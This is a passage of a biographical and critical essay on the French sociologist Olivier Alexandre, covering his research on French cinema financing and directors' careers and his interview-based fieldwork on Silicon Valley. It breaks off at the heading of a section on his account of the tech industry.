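# Olivier Alexandre: from the sociology of French cinema to Silicon Valley

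## Training, research posts and early studies of culture

Olivier Alexandre is a French sociologist of culture and technology. He holds a permanent post at the CNRS, France's national public research organisation, and is deputy director of one of its research units, the Centre Internet et Société (CIS). He is known for two long studies: *La Règle de l'exception* (2015), on French cinema, and *La Tech* (2023), on Silicon Valley, which the University of California Press published in English as *Tech* in 2025. His work on film led him to Silicon Valley. After his doctorate, he studied how digital technology was affecting the cultural industries, and he tried and failed to study Netflix before his larger study of the technology industry.

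### From the EHESS to the CNRS

Most of the dates in his career come from a single page, Coursalytics' *Olivier Alexandre*, which reproduces his profile at Sciences Po, the Paris university of political and social sciences, in a directory of executive courses. Other biographical notes confirm the main institutions but seldom the years, so the years are slightly less certain than the institutions.

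By that account he prepared his doctorate between 2006 and 2012 at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris school for research and graduate teaching in the social sciences. It was a good place to study culture. His later survey of his discipline, *What does 'Culture' Mean in French?* (Alexandre, 2018), lists the sociologists under whom a Parisian student starting out after 2000 could work. Seven of them were at the EHESS, including Pierre-Michel Menger, who had studied employment in film and television, and Nathalie Heinich, who had written on contemporary art. Alexandre's thesis dealt with the organisation of the French film industry and the importance it gives to authorship. It became *La Règle de l'exception*, which *Grandeur et misère des cinéastes français* (Jouvenet, 2015) describes as a portrait of directors struggling to stay in their profession.

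He taught at the EHESS in 2010 and 2011 and spent the following year as a visiting scholar at Northwestern University. From 2012 to 2015 he held a post at the University of Avignon, which the directory lists as "associate professor". For 2015, Coursalytics lists him at Avignon, the EHESS, the Sorbonne Nouvelle, Stanford and the LabEx ICCA, a publicly funded research network on the cultural industries, where he was a postdoctoral researcher. He remained at Stanford as a visiting scholar into 2016.

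The CNRS recruited Alexandre in 2017. Its page *Olivier Alexandre* gives his grade as *chargé de recherche*, one below *directeur de recherche*. The usual translation, "research fellow", can mislead because it suggests a temporary position. A chargé de recherche is a tenured public servant, chosen by national competition, who works full time on research and has no obligation to teach. Alexandre has nonetheless been an adjunct at Sciences Po since 2018. His contributor page in AOC, a French online journal of ideas, is also titled *Olivier Alexandre* and mentions the teaching too.

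Alexandre's first base at the CNRS was LIP6, the computer science laboratory on the Jussieu campus in Paris, which the 2018 article gives as his address. It was an unusual place for a sociologist of film. The CIS did not exist until 2019, when, according to the *CV de Francesca Musiani*, Musiani founded it with Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay. Musiani is a CNRS researcher who works on internet governance. The University of California Press calls Alexandre a founding member. Both statements can be true, since a research unit's first members need not all be its founders, but he should not be credited with creating it. *Olivier Alexandre*, a contributor's note in La Vie des idées, an online review of books and ideas, gives his present title as deputy director, a post Musiani has also held.

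The CIS is a small CNRS unit whose staff includes permanent researchers qualified to supervise doctorates in sociology, public law and media studies, along with engineers, doctoral students and researchers hired for particular projects. Musiani, for example, has studied encryption in messaging services, web archiving, and how people in Russia, including internet providers, resist state surveillance and censorship online. Visitors have included the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, in 2019, and the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who spent much of 2024 there.

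### Independent cinemas, festivals and the "indie" label

Alexandre was publishing on film well before he finished his thesis. The catalogue livres-cinema.info lists *Utopia: À la recherche d'un cinéma alternatif* ("in search of an alternative cinema"), which L'Harmattan published under his name in 2007. It groups the book with his later ones on film, so the author is very probably the same man. Utopia is a circuit of independent cinemas in France with a history of cultural and political activism. One of its cinemas is in Avignon, where Alexandre later worked.

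Ten years later, Alexandre returned to the question of what "independent" means in *Culture et (in)dépendance* (2017), which he edited with Sophie Noël and Aurélie Pinto for the ICCA network's series at the publisher Peter Lang. Its twelve contributions cover publishing, cinema, music, the media and popular science, with cases from Europe and the United States. According to the description carried by Indigo, a Canadian bookseller, more and more people in the arts since the 1970s have claimed to be independent, alternative or underground, presenting their work as an alternative to the big groups and the mainstream. This claim has been so successful that "independent" has become a mark of quality. Because a mark of quality can be sold, it is no longer clear that the word describes any particular way of working.

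The editors argue that independence is a social construction that depends on the institutions and markets around it. An independent publisher or label alternates between craft production and trying to build a lasting business. The editors deliberately avoid what the volume's description calls the ritual denunciation of the majors, the handful of companies that dominate a sector. The title of Habrand's (2017) chapter, *My Major is Indie*, reflects the confusion of categories. An account of how the term "independent" came about doesn't establish whether independent producers make better or freer work, but the comparison can show how the same claim to independence is supported differently in different trades.

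In the years after his thesis, Alexandre also studied three festivals: Cannes for film, Avignon for theatre and the Transmusicales, a music festival in Rennes. His Coursalytics profile describes them as emblematic French festivals and lists this work alongside his research on the digital transformation of the cultural industries. The profile links books to his thesis, his research on independence and his study of critics, but none to the festivals. The sociologist Emmanuel Ethis had already studied Cannes (2001) and Avignon (2002), and both studies appear in Alexandre's 2018 table of research funded by the French Ministry of Culture.

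### Who works with whom

A second line of research concerned the people around the artist. In *Lo singular colectivo*, an article in a Spanish-language journal of network analysis, Alexandre and Lamberbourg (2014) challenged the idea of the film director as a solitary creator. They drew on two surveys, from 2004 to 2006 and from 2008 to 2012, with more than 200 in-depth interviews in total. The interviewees were directors, actors and technicians, as well as the producers, distributors and other intermediaries between a film and its public. Alexandre and Lamberbourg argued that directors seem to create alone because everyone else's work passes through them, and that their prominence is real but comes from being at the centre of a group.

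The group forms through ties between pairs of people. New directors know few technicians and have little credibility with established ones, so they find their first team through film school, short films and friends of friends. Each recruit then brings people he or she trusts, as when an art director arrives with a set decorator and a head of construction. If the film does well, critics mostly praise the director, who then owes the crew something and can return the favour by hiring them again. Rehiring also saves time. One director who had made ten features said that he and his regular team hardly needed to speak. These ties can be uncomfortably close. An editor told the researchers that she knew enough about her directors to destroy them, but never would.

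Such partnerships often end after three or four features. The article follows the career of the director Dominique Cabrera and lists 21 people who worked with her on one to three films up to 1995. Three of them continued to work with her. But the partners she kept, including her cinematographer, editor and sound engineer, stayed with her from short formats to long ones. The two sociologists rebuilt her network by hand from her filmography, and they acknowledge that the usual measures of network position mean little for a network drawn around one person. The case illustrates the argument more than it tests it, so the general claim depends on the interviews.

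The article calls the largest of these circles a "family", a word Alexandre used again four years later in the title of a book, *La Sainte Famille des Cahiers du cinéma* ("the holy family", 2018). *Cahiers du cinéma* is the magazine whose young critics of the 1950s, François Truffaut among them, promoted the idea of the director as author and then became directors themselves. The 152-page pocket book asks what a critic is, which is hard to answer because criticism has no settled place among occupations. A critic is neither a filmmaker nor a teacher, and is not quite a journalist or fully a writer. According to livres-cinema.info, the book draws on an inquiry among people who had contributed to the magazine over the previous fifty years. Coursalytics describes the research as an ethnography of critics' activity and living conditions. The magazine's fame makes it a special case, since a critic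 on a regional daily has the same uncertain occupation without the prestige.

### Turning the method on sociologists

In *Sociologie des cinéphiles* (2010), a review of a book on film lovers by Laurent Jullier and Jean-Marc Leveratto, Alexandre wrote that French sociology had long had an unhappy relationship with cinema, which had really changed only in the 2000s. Jullier and Leveratto wanted to put the ordinary viewer's love of film on the same footing as the scholar's, and to explain both by pleasure. Alexandre liked the project but had two criticisms. He thought that explaining film-going by pleasure left out its austere and quarrelsome kinds, including evenings when friends put on a bad film to tear it apart. He also found the book at times hostile to learned film lovers, an attitude that, if taken to its conclusion, would replace one arbitrary hierarchy with another.

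Eight years later he tried to apply the same even-handedness to his own colleagues. In the 2018 article, he studied the sociology of culture in France as an activity, much as one would study artists at work, without judging whose research was good. He went through the Ministry of Culture's archives on the research it had supported, 47 articles in *Le Monde*, 12 textbooks and review articles, and the register of French doctoral theses, where he identified 357 on culture defended between 1985 and 2017. He also interviewed 34 sociologists, from doctoral students to emeritus professors, and attended six symposia and 24 seminars.

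Alexandre accepts only part of the common view that the French state shaped this field by funding the arts and then research on them. The ministry's research service paid for many surveys, whatever the researchers' school of thought, but he traces the field's ideas further back, to the anthropological tradition of Émile Durkheim, Marcel Mauss and Claude Lévi-Strauss. He also points out that the arts were the central theme of only 30% of the theses. The rest dealt with subjects such as education, sport, the media and everyday life.

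Although these sociologists have much in common, they describe themselves as divided. Alexandre counts eight schools, each gathered around leading figures and their concepts. He calls their divisions "fractal", a term the American sociologist Andrew Abbott had applied to academic disciplines, because the same division reappears at every scale. Followers of Pierre Bourdieu, the dominant figure in the field, oppose the pragmatists, who start from what people do and say in particular situations. Among Bourdieu's followers, the old then oppose the young. The basic unit is the pair, typically two close collaborators who become rivals. The word "culture" itself serves as an emblem, since listeners can tell which group a speaker belongs to by what the speaker means by it.

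The interviews supply the best evidence for this. One senior sociologist who called himself a pragmatist thought that Bourdieu's *Distinction*, the 1979 study of class and taste, had settled its question and didn't need to be redone. His pragmatist friends were appalled when he said so, and he had learned to keep the opinion to himself. Interviewees also tended to describe their own path as unique and their colleagues' as typical of a school. Examiners had labelled one former doctoral student a follower of Menger, but the student regarded the thesis as a refutation of Menger.

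Alexandre was studying a small world in which he had to make his own career. He anonymized the interviewees and limited quotations because reputations were at stake. This protects the interviewees but makes it harder for readers to check how he distinguished the eight schools.

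## La Règle de l'exception and the organisation of French cinema

In *La Règle de l'exception* ("the rule of the exception"), Alexandre tries to explain why a film industry that honours its directors so highly makes it so hard for them to keep directing.

Alexandre did the research between 2008 and 2012. *L'industrie du code*, his slides for a later lecture on Silicon Valley, lists more than 200 interviews, archives, data he compiled himself, and observations of shoots, editing, press screenings, cinemas, parties and the Cannes festival. The number of interviews is a little uncertain, because his article with Lamberbourg gives the same total for two surveys. Alexandre watched films being shot, but Jouvenet observes that the book follows directors more in their work as project managers, looking for partners and money, than on the set.

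### Why an "ecology"

Alexandre finds fault with three concepts sociologists already used to describe worlds like French cinema. Bourdieu's "field" is a social space with its own stakes, in which artists compete for their peers' recognition as well as for money. Alexandre thinks it is too closed for an industry with such porous borders. "Market" fits badly because much of the sector is non-commercial and people in it often act against their economic interest. The American sociologist Howard Becker's "art worlds" are the chains of people who cooperate to produce a work. Alexandre keeps the chains but adds the ministries, funding bodies and television channels that shape them from above. He also adds "antiworlds", made up of the defeated, the precarious and the anonymous, who are invisible but outnumber everyone else.

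Alexandre settles on the word "ecology", which he takes from Abbott. An ecology is a set of linked social worlds with porous borders, whose exchanges shape each of them. Much of what matters therefore happens at the borders, and in France the most important one lies between cinema and television. Film people long disdained television, and many saw working for it as a step down, as Alexandre told Joseph Confavreux in *The artistic triumph and economic failure of France's subsidised film industry*, a 2013 interview for the news site Mediapart. Yet television paid for their films, and the two worlds depend on each other even though the people in them feel separate.

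Calling French cinema an "ecology" rather than a "field" may make little difference. In the textbook *Sociologie du cinéma*, Pinto and Mary (2021), who thank Alexandre for his advice, present his ecology and Becker's worlds as alternatives to the field. But they point out that both approaches reveal the same "relative autonomy", meaning that cinema follows its own rules even though politics, the media and technology put pressure on it. Followers of Bourdieu make a similar claim.

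The more substantial disagreement is about the main division in French cinema. Pinto and Mary place it between commercial films and films by recognised authors. Alexandre divides people by professional success, so that an established producer and an established director have more in common than either has with a struggling member of their own trade. Both divisions can exist at once, but Pinto and Mary's is more useful for explaining which films people admire, while Alexandre's is more useful for explaining careers, his main concern.

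### The three circles

Alexandre pictures the profession as three concentric circles, with employment becoming less stable towards the edge. The insiders at the centre make the decisions. The integrated professionals around them work regularly. The outsiders, who form the outer and largest circle, keep a foothold in the business, sometimes in desperate conditions. Members of each circle share a pattern of employment and tend to come from similar social backgrounds. People move fairly easily between occupations inside a circle but seldom from one circle to another. The few who change circles receive a great deal of publicity, which makes moving up look more likely than it is.

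In the Mediapart interview, Alexandre said that about 20% of the people in the business take 80% of the resources. He presented this as a general estimate for the cultural industries, not as a measurement from his own survey.

Mazel, in *Financer une niche par le crowdfunding*, looks more closely at the outer circle. He examined 15 French campaigns between 2010 and 2018 to fund horror, fantasy or science-fiction features online, and conducted 13 interviews with the people behind them. Most of his findings match Alexandre's description of outsiders. The campaigners were men between 25 and 45 who lived on other jobs, help from family, unemployment benefit or the minimum income, and who put more into film than they got out of it. They were ashamed of their situation but thought their art justified it. They didn't object in principle to the big channels, but stayed away because they expected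 a refusal. Mazel chose a marginal group and used Alexandre's categories to describe it, so his study illustrates the outer circle but doesn't test whether there are really three circles.

Jouvenet finds Alexandre's portraits of individual directors a little too definite. Alexandre is sceptical of directors who call themselves self-taught, and stresses how much their social origins still count. But French film schools favour theory, so directors learn most of their craft on the job, and Alexandre says little about how they do it. If they keep learning from one film to the next, their backgrounds may explain less about which circle they end up in than he suggests.

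### Where the money comes from

The "cultural exception" is the French policy of shielding culture from ordinary market and trade rules through subsidies, quotas and investment obligations. Cinema is its main symbol, although the film industry is small. Alexandre put the industry's revenues at about 1.5 billion euros, compared with 3 billion for books and more than 10 billion for television. When France defended the exception in talks on the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, the government brought film people such as the director Bertrand Tavernier and the actor Gérard Depardieu, but no novelists or singers.

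Since 1948 a tax of about 11% on every cinema ticket has gone to the Centre national du cinéma (CNC), the public film agency, which uses it to support new French films. Many of those tickets are for American films, so the tax transfers money from Hollywood to French producers. At first the CNC divided the money among producers according to how well their earlier films had done. In 1959 the government added the "advance on receipts", for which a committee selects projects on merit. The producer is supposed to repay the advance from the film's earnings.

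Television entered film financing in the 1980s, when cinema audiences were falling. Pinto and Mary give 411 million admissions in 1957, 201 million in 1982 and 116 million in 1992. The government was then creating new channels and privatising an old one, and Alexandre describes a tacit pact in which the state helped powerful broadcasters establish themselves and they had to pay for films in return. They contribute a share of their turnover through the CNC and also invest directly. In 2013 Alexandre put the direct investment at 45 million euros a year for TF1, the main private channel, and at 9% of turnover for the pay channel Canal+, the industry's largest backer.

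These payments depend on broadcasters' turnover, so film production could rise while attendance fell. By 2013 France was making about 200 films a year, almost twice as many as 25 years earlier, and each one spent less time in cinemas. Alexandre thought the pact had been fair at the start, because films drew viewers to the channels, but had become harder to defend. Films accounted for 49 of the 100 most-watched programmes on French television in 1993, but only six in 2011.

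The pact also gave television executives influence over French cinema. Alexandre devotes a chapter to Pierre Chevalier, who ran the fiction department at the Franco-German channel Arte in the 1990s. Chevalier had once babysat for the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, and he drew on Deleuze's ideas in deciding what to support. His case is a good example of why Alexandre looks at borders, because a philosopher's ideas influenced French films through a television office.

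Producers changed as well. They no longer provide most of the money, but take a director's project round the "counters", as Alexandre calls the CNC and the channels. Older producers spoke of faith and vocation, while a younger one told Alexandre that he loved creators the way farmers love their cows.

A French film thus has two loosely linked markets, one for finance before it is made and one for the public afterwards. The cinema release now serves to make the film known, while the money comes from financing beforehand or from later sales. Alexandre used this to explain the high fees that had caused a public row in 2012. Stars and producers negotiate their pay while the film is being financed, so they earn it regardless of the box office. Success with the public still matters somewhat, since a producer whose films all fail eventually loses the funders' trust.

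### The ideology of the author

French law gives the director the final cut, the last word on the finished version of a film. In the United States the producer usually has it. Alexandre sees this rule as one support for what he calls the "ideology of the author", the belief that a film is the work of its director, which is backed by law and institutions. The critics who became the New Wave directors around 1960 borrowed the idea from literature. *Développer des cinéastes-auteurs aujourd'hui en France* (Coucoureux, 2021), a graduation thesis from the film school La Fémis, quotes an article in which Alexandre traces directors' primacy to both the New Wave myth and legal protection, from the intellectual property code to the advance on receipts.

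Alexandre calls the belief an ideology without meaning that it is simply false. Funders use it to judge projects, and producers and crews use it to decide whose wishes come first. A director in France has more authority than one in Hollywood because everyone around the director acts on the belief.

In a preface on the work of the film scholar Geneviève Sellier, Chollet takes a harsher view of this history, arguing that the advance on receipts helped make the author a sacred figure, a heroic defender of true art against American commerce. She connects this cult of the author with misogyny in French film. Some of Sellier's opponents deny that the funding system is connected to sexual violence in the industry. Alexandre's complaint is that the system also fails most of the authors it celebrates.

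The reason, he argues, is that policymakers treat new directors as the source of new art. Since the late 1960s they have supported a circuit of short films where beginners can learn and be noticed, and the CNC favours first features. In 2013 Alexandre put the number of first films at between 30 and 80 a year, about a third of French production. The share has hardly changed since. Coucoureux counts 70 first films in 2019, or 29.2%.

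### One director's path

A hypothetical French director starts at 28, the average age according to a figure that Alexandre and Lamberbourg cite. She learned mostly theory at film school and picked up the practical side on short films, which she and her friends made by working for one another. One friend's producer becomes interested in her. Producers treat such groups as deposits of talent to be mined, and Jean-Michel Rey of Rezo Films described his own experience in almost these terms. He said he had married into a family: he took on Catherine Corsini, whose best friend turned out to be Cédric Kahn, whose own best friend was Ismaël Ferroukhi, and Rey produced a short film by Ferroukhi.

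The producer takes her script to the CNC, where one panel for the advance on receipts considers only first features, so she competes with other beginners. Some regional funds and Arte also favour first films. She has to interest people in a few sentences, and the signal they trust most is who has agreed to work with her. She gets her money, but not much of it. The average budget of a first film in 2019 was 1.73 million euros. She has the final cut. The critics are gentle, as they often are with beginners, but few people buy tickets.

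Poor sales alone need not end a director's career after her first feature, since the French system tolerates commercial failure. But she is no longer a newcomer, so her second script goes to a different panel, where she competes with established directors such as Robert Guédiguian. Meanwhile, dozens of beginners have arrived to take her place. Coucoureux cites research by Karim Hammou and three colleagues that puts the chance of making a second feature within five years at about 28%.

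Mazel's findings suggest that raising the money online, without going through the counters, would have been worse. His campaigns raised 8,674 euros on average, or 4,886 without the most successful one, and other professionals saw a self-financed feature as a sign of isolation. She would have used up her one chance to be a first-time director, the best-funded position in French cinema, on a film that few in the business took seriously.

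### The price of new talent

Alexandre calls the result a *nasse*, or fish trap, though the image is imperfect because almost as many directors leave as enter. Becoming a director is rewarding in the short run but risky over time. He concludes that the system consecrates authors without securing the conditions they need to express themselves. The New Wave critics admired directors who built up a body of work, but the policy they inspired now gives only a minority of directors the time to do so.

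Alexandre's remedy starts with the CNC, which he wants to do more to support talented directors over time. Jouvenet agrees that the sacrifices currently made for artistic innovation look excessive. He thinks the policy attends to the variety of French films and much less to the lives of the people who make them. But he complains that Alexandre never says whether officials chose this outcome knowingly or were naive about it. The answer would affect the remedy, because officials who had overlooked the turnover might change course once they saw it, but if they had accepted it for the sake of variety, their priorities would have to change.

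It is also unclear how much of the turnover the policy causes. Alexandre said in 2013 that directors in Hollywood hardly ever get a second chance after a serious flop, so careers can be short even without public help for beginners. The 28% figure covers only France, and comparing how often directors make a second film in different countries would help to settle this. Hammou and his colleagues also found that a director's prospects depend mostly on the audience if the first film was commercial or mid-budget, but also on critical recognition if it was cheaper. The CNC's preference for newcomers cannot explain all these exits equally well.

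Coucoureux also objects that several directors who emerged in the 2010s, including Justine Triet and Quentin Dupieux, kept working, and that their reputation as authors seems to have helped them. Damien Manivel released four features from 2015 onwards by keeping budgets between 150,000 and 200,000 euros and producing them through his own company. Alexandre never denied that a minority of directors succeed, though, and these are among them. Their careers show that the label of author can help a director who has already got past the second film, but they provide little evidence about directors who never made a second.

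The case for reform is stronger where it rests on arithmetic. The economist Claude Forest, whom Coucoureux also quotes, points out that the larger the share of first films, the smaller each new director's chance of making a second. Unless the total number of films grows, helping more directors to continue means admitting fewer beginners, which is a real loss because some of those turned away would have made good films.

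### Since 2015

The book describes film financing as it stood in 2015, before France extended investment obligations to foreign streaming services. Since 2021, companies such as Netflix have had to spend at least a fifth of their French revenue on European and French productions. Alexandre had made the case for such a step in 2013, when he said that taxing Netflix and Google would make them full players in the cultural economy. He doubted it would happen because regulators, unlike these companies, did not operate across borders. The first head of Canal+ had played golf with President Mitterrand, and Alexandre doubted that the head of Google was on similar terms with François Hollande.

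Cinemas have meanwhile lost more of their audience. Ayme (2025), writing in *Le Monde*, expected about 155 million admissions in France that year, at least 20% below the pre-Covid level. He blamed the growth of streaming platforms and the ageing of the generation that learned to love cinema in film clubs and from *Cahiers du cinéma*.

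## How he studied Silicon Valley

Alexandre's study of Silicon Valley began as a study of Netflix. He was finishing his book on French cinema when the company launched in France in 2014, and people in the French film industry were worried. In University of California Press' *Q&A with Olivier Alexandre* (2025), he explained that they had dealt with Hollywood for a century, but this competitor came from northern California. He obtained funding for a postdoctoral project on Netflix's business model, organisation and culture.

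### Fred Turner and the Netflix project

Alexandre owed his base near Netflix's headquarters in Los Gatos, south of San Francisco, to Fred Turner, a Stanford professor of communication. Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* traces the links between the hippies of the 1960s and the computer industry. Alexandre tells the story in his essay for *Retour d'utopie* by Alexandre, Cazals and colleagues (2023), a collection on Turner's influence. In 2012 his department at Avignon needed someone to lecture on digital technology. Nobody there specialised in it, and the department secretary advised him to take the lectures in the hope of a permanent job. Until then he had been suspicious of Silicon Valley's services and kept his distance from them. He found most histories of computing hard to teach to students who cared more about culture than about integrated circuits, but Turner's book was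 the exception.

Alexandre interviewed Turner and then invited him to Paris, despite having no post or budget at the time. Some weeks after the visit, Alexandre asked about coming to Stanford for a month or two to study Netflix. With Turner's support, he became a visiting scholar there and stayed much longer.

Alexandre rode his bicycle to Netflix's Los Gatos campus and found no fences, walls or guards. The company had put its culture memo online, and some of its employees published technical articles that anyone could read. But he could not enter a building without permission from the public relations team, which meant several rounds of interviews and checks. If the team refused, nobody would talk to him. He thought only well-known journalists got this kind of access to a large technology company. He was a foreigner with no contacts, no car, little money and poor English, and the project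 failed.

The obstacles were partly legal. Alexandre (2022) explains in *Culture as a Universal Variable*, a journal article based on the fieldwork, that companies in the region require a non-disclosure agreement for access. They tell employees not to speak to outsiders without authorisation, and confidentiality clauses usually still bind people who leave. The same companies work to impress visiting executives from other industries. In CNRS Le Journal's *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, Alexandre spoke of a "double black box" because he could see inside neither the companies nor their technologies.

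In *Tech*, a short essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, Alexandre writes that code, companies and people in the technology industry all look open, and are, but only to those with something to bet, buy or sell. He calls this the "transparency paradox". What people bring might be money, programming skills, a network, knowledge of a foreign market or even a hobby such as climbing. Alexandre had nothing to offer that Netflix wanted.

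One failed project is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Many large companies keep researchers out, and a sociologist would not expect free access to a bank either. Alexandre's account of his dealings with individuals makes the paradox more convincing, because he met much the same rule where no public relations team controlled access.

### From cold messages to introductions

While he was stuck, Alexandre looked for a sociological study of Silicon Valley as a whole and could not find one, so he decided to write it. When Turner became head of Stanford's communication department, he had also remarked on how little fieldwork there was on the Valley. He urged colleagues to follow the post-war researchers of Chicago and Boston, who had studied the industrial changes around them. Stanford and Berkeley, the two big local universities, tended to hire people who worked on national subjects.

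Alexandre described his routine in CNRS News' *Silicon Valley, a sociologist in the tech kingdom* (2023). He got up at 6:30, spent the day at his computer collecting data and writing to strangers, and went to bed at midnight. At most 10% of the people he wrote to replied, and only half of those replies led to an interview. At that rate, 150 interviews would have required some 3,000 messages.

The number of requests probably explains some of the silence. According to the 2022 article, the most sought-after venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, received about 100 requests a day in the mid-2010s, up from 200 a month around 2000. (Alexandre calls this a four- or five-fold increase, but by his own figures it is at least tenfold.) Nobody can meet that many people, and few newcomers have a local reputation to judge them by.

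People in Silicon Valley usually meet through an "introduction". If A wants to meet C, A goes through B, who knows them both. B vouches for A, who then owes B a favor, and C may later owe B one too. Writing directly to C seldom works. Alexandre reproduces a 2016 guide to Silicon Valley etiquette in which Romain Serman adds that an introduction should benefit all three people and that nobody can be forced to make one. The convention saves time, but it also makes it hard to find people who want company for its own sake. Alexandre told CNRS News that even in their leisure time, people may treat one another as a means to something.

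Alexandre first needed to know people who could introduce him to others, and he started with his compatriots. French newcomers often avoid other French people, which he considers a mistake because about half the region's population comes from abroad and expatriates give one another contacts and information. Between six and eight in the evening, he went to meet-ups and to pitch contests, where entrepreneurs have a few minutes to present a project. These events suited him because everyone there hoped to meet someone useful. Through Turner, he also attended the anniversary of the Trips Festival, a celebrated counterculture event of the 1960s, and a Burning Man evening at the Battery, an exclusive San Francisco club. Burning Man is an annual festival in the Nevada desert that draws many technology workers.

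People who agreed to see Alexandre offered him 15, 30 or 60 minutes. They expected visitors to be punctual, answer emails the same day and avoid jokes. Established professionals explain these rules freely on blogs and at conferences, which attracts more newcomers. They then use the rules as a test, since someone who arrives late may also be unreliable in business. Learning how to get interviews therefore also taught him about his subject.

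Alexandre regards his own experience as typical of people who come to Silicon Valley to try their luck. He moved several times in two years because of the rents, and his early excitement gave way to discouragement. The comparison is fair when it comes to getting access, but an entrepreneur who fails to meet investors may lose a company, while Alexandre had a fellowship and could use his failures as material for a book.

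### Interviews, observations and dates

In 2023 Alexandre put the total at more than 2,000 observations and nearly 150 interviews, with two years spent on site. His slides for a December 2020 lecture give 146 interviews and date the study from 2015 to 2020. The 2022 article gives 147 interviews, and by 2025 he was saying "more than 150". In the 2023 interview he said the study lasted seven years, and in a 2025 interview with his American publisher he said ten. The end date is also approximate, since he says he finished the book in 2025, right before Donald Trump's second election, which took place in November 2024.

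These figures are compatible, and they show that he had done nearly all the interviews by the end of 2020. So hardly any of them can cover the industry after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or when many tech leaders supported Trump two years later. For those years his account has to rely on other material.

The 2022 article gives the fullest breakdown of the observations: 43 companies, 38 meet-ups, 28 pitch contests, five conferences, three hackathons (short events at which programmers build something together) and two bootcamps (intensive courses). These add up to 119 settings, so the figure of 2,000 must count something smaller, perhaps separate scenes or conversations.

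Alexandre chose companies to match the make-up of the region, using the stages by which start-ups raise money. They included seed companies, most of which had no employees yet; companies in their first, second and third large rounds of funding, with a few dozen to 500 staff; "unicorns" valued at more than a billion dollars; and companies listed on the stock market. This kept the digital giants in proportion, since he estimates that they account for less than 10% of the region's jobs.

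Alexandre took his data on company size from Crunchbase, a commercial database of technology companies. The data cover 14,568 companies, and about three quarters of those whose size is known had 50 employees or fewer. He told CNRS News that half had fewer than ten, but his own table puts the share with ten or fewer at about 35%.

The interviewees included entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers, developers, designers, data analysts, journalists, public employees and researchers. A third of the workers among them had left the region after five years. This strengthens the sample, because a study limited to people who stayed would have given too favorable a picture of the region.

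He also learned to distrust what people told him. By his account, about nine in ten projects fail, and people tell stories about themselves partly to keep some control over how others see them. Written records provide a check on these stories, and the 2020 slides list trials, public hearings, press coverage, LinkedIn profiles and archives at Stanford. By 2025 he was working with data on 15,000 companies, and he listed five colleagues alongside it, including the sociologists Samuel Coavoux and Tommaso Venturini. One of their charts shows 30,753 investment deals between 2011 and 2021, of which 9,691 were seed rounds. Such data can show how common an interviewee's experience was, but not what it was like.

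### Four errors to avoid

In the 2025 interview with his publisher, Alexandre named four mistakes that people make when they study technology.

Alexandre tried to describe how the industry is organised, which he thinks has stayed the same while the companies changed. He wanted to avoid the "mayfly syndrome", the habit of chasing whatever shines at the moment, as insects do at night. Yahoo! was one of the giants when he began, but within a few years people in the industry were joking about it, and a book about the company would have become dated too.

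In the "entrepreneurial myth", founders are heroes born with exceptional gifts. Alexandre thinks despising them is no better, because that also leaves their money and influence unexplained. One interviewee, a serial entrepreneur who arrived in 1998, claimed to have had the idea for Facebook in 2000. It came to nothing because a secretary said the person who mattered was unavailable. Nobody can know whether the idea would have worked, but histories centered on successful founders leave out people like this interviewee.

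"Techno-moralism" means judging technology only as right or wrong, whether as an enthusiast or as a critic. Alexandre finds moral arguments useless during fieldwork because people's values are too personal. He prefers to explain those values and then point out where behavior departs from them. Netflix, for example, advertised its transparency but did not let him into its building.

He does not always manage to stay neutral. In the same interview he declines to say whether Sam Altman of OpenAI is right to seek trillions of dollars, or whether Elon Musk is right to make Mars the absolute priority. He then asks how such plans limit the futures everyone else can choose from, and whether people should have a democratic way to choose. These are good questions, but by asking them he shows he has already decided that a few entrepreneurs have too much say.

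The "Disneyland effect" comes from the number of attractions. Silicon Valley has conferences, product demonstrations, parties and court battles almost every day, and a researcher can enjoy them all and learn very little. Alexandre's evening at the Battery would have been an example if he had brought back only the names of the people he saw there. In an amusement park one can be a visitor, an employee, the designer or the owner, but Alexandre chose to be an observer. He guarded against all four errors mainly by taking his time, and he describes the book as "a slow study of a fast-moving industry".

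### Looking at an industry that hides its work

He returned to the problem at a symposium in Avignon in December 2025, with slides titled *On y voit (presque) rien*, roughly "you can see (almost) nothing" (Alexandre, 2025). Near the start, the slides show an official photograph of Netflix's headquarters, then list three obstacles that make the industry a "social black box": people ignore the researcher, the public relations team steps in, or there is a non-disclosure agreement.

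In his slides, Alexandre then considers where to look, what to look at and how. Silicon Valley is usually explained by capital, talent and culture, and he labels all three "prénotions", Durkheim's word for the ready-made ideas that a sociologist should set aside before investigating. He then turns to how people work together, and shows Serman's list of manners again. This approach makes sense for a secretive industry, because a company can hide its code but its founders still have to meet strangers, raise money and recruit, and much of that happens where an observer can watch.

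This method works best for studying how people get into Silicon Valley and find partners, and less well for studying what happens inside the largest companies. Alexandre did observe some of them, and his interviewees could describe their jobs. Abélès (2023), in *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest*, a review of the French edition, thinks the part on developers is the most interesting because it shows their stress, their constant trial and error and the many projects that lead nowhere. But developers bound by confidentiality clauses can't speak freely, and few developers were present when executives decided what to launch. The method cannot settle why a company like Netflix or Google made a particular decision.

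Introductions also affect the sample, because they lead to people with contacts and a reason to help. Alexandre does not say how many of his interviewees he reached through the French community. His lists of interviewees do not include the cleaners, guards and canteen staff whose insecure lives he has described in public. He may well be right about them, but the interviews are not evidence for what he says.

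Reviewers have disagreed about how much of an insider Alexandre became. In Abélès's view, being a foreigner freed him from the fascination that runs through most writing on the region, but the book still stays within the categories of local developers and investors, such as "player", its term for the typical entrepreneur. Turner, quoted in Startup-Book's *Tech* (2023), praised Alexandre as an outsider who had become an insider for long enough to learn the system. Turner is hardly a neutral judge, having helped bring Alexandre to Stanford. Still, the two assessments are similar, since anyone who spends years learning how to get introductions will probably adopt some of the insiders' ways of thinking.

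Abélès also regrets that the book doesn't compare Silicon Valley with other technology regions. Without a comparison, Alexandre can show that people there rely on introductions, but not that introductions helped the region succeed, because less successful places may use them just as much. Other scholars have compared technology regions, notably AnnaLee Saxenian, who wrote about Silicon Valley and the Boston area in 1994. Alexandre draws on her work, but his own observations come only from Silicon Valley.

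## His account of Silicon Valley and his public views on AI

In *La Tech*, Alexandre tries to explain Silicon Valley without relying on its famous founders. "The star is the system," he writes in his essay for Rorotoko, meaning the combination of people, capital, code, data and infrastructure that keeps producing technology companies while particular founders and firms come and go.

### The system and the player

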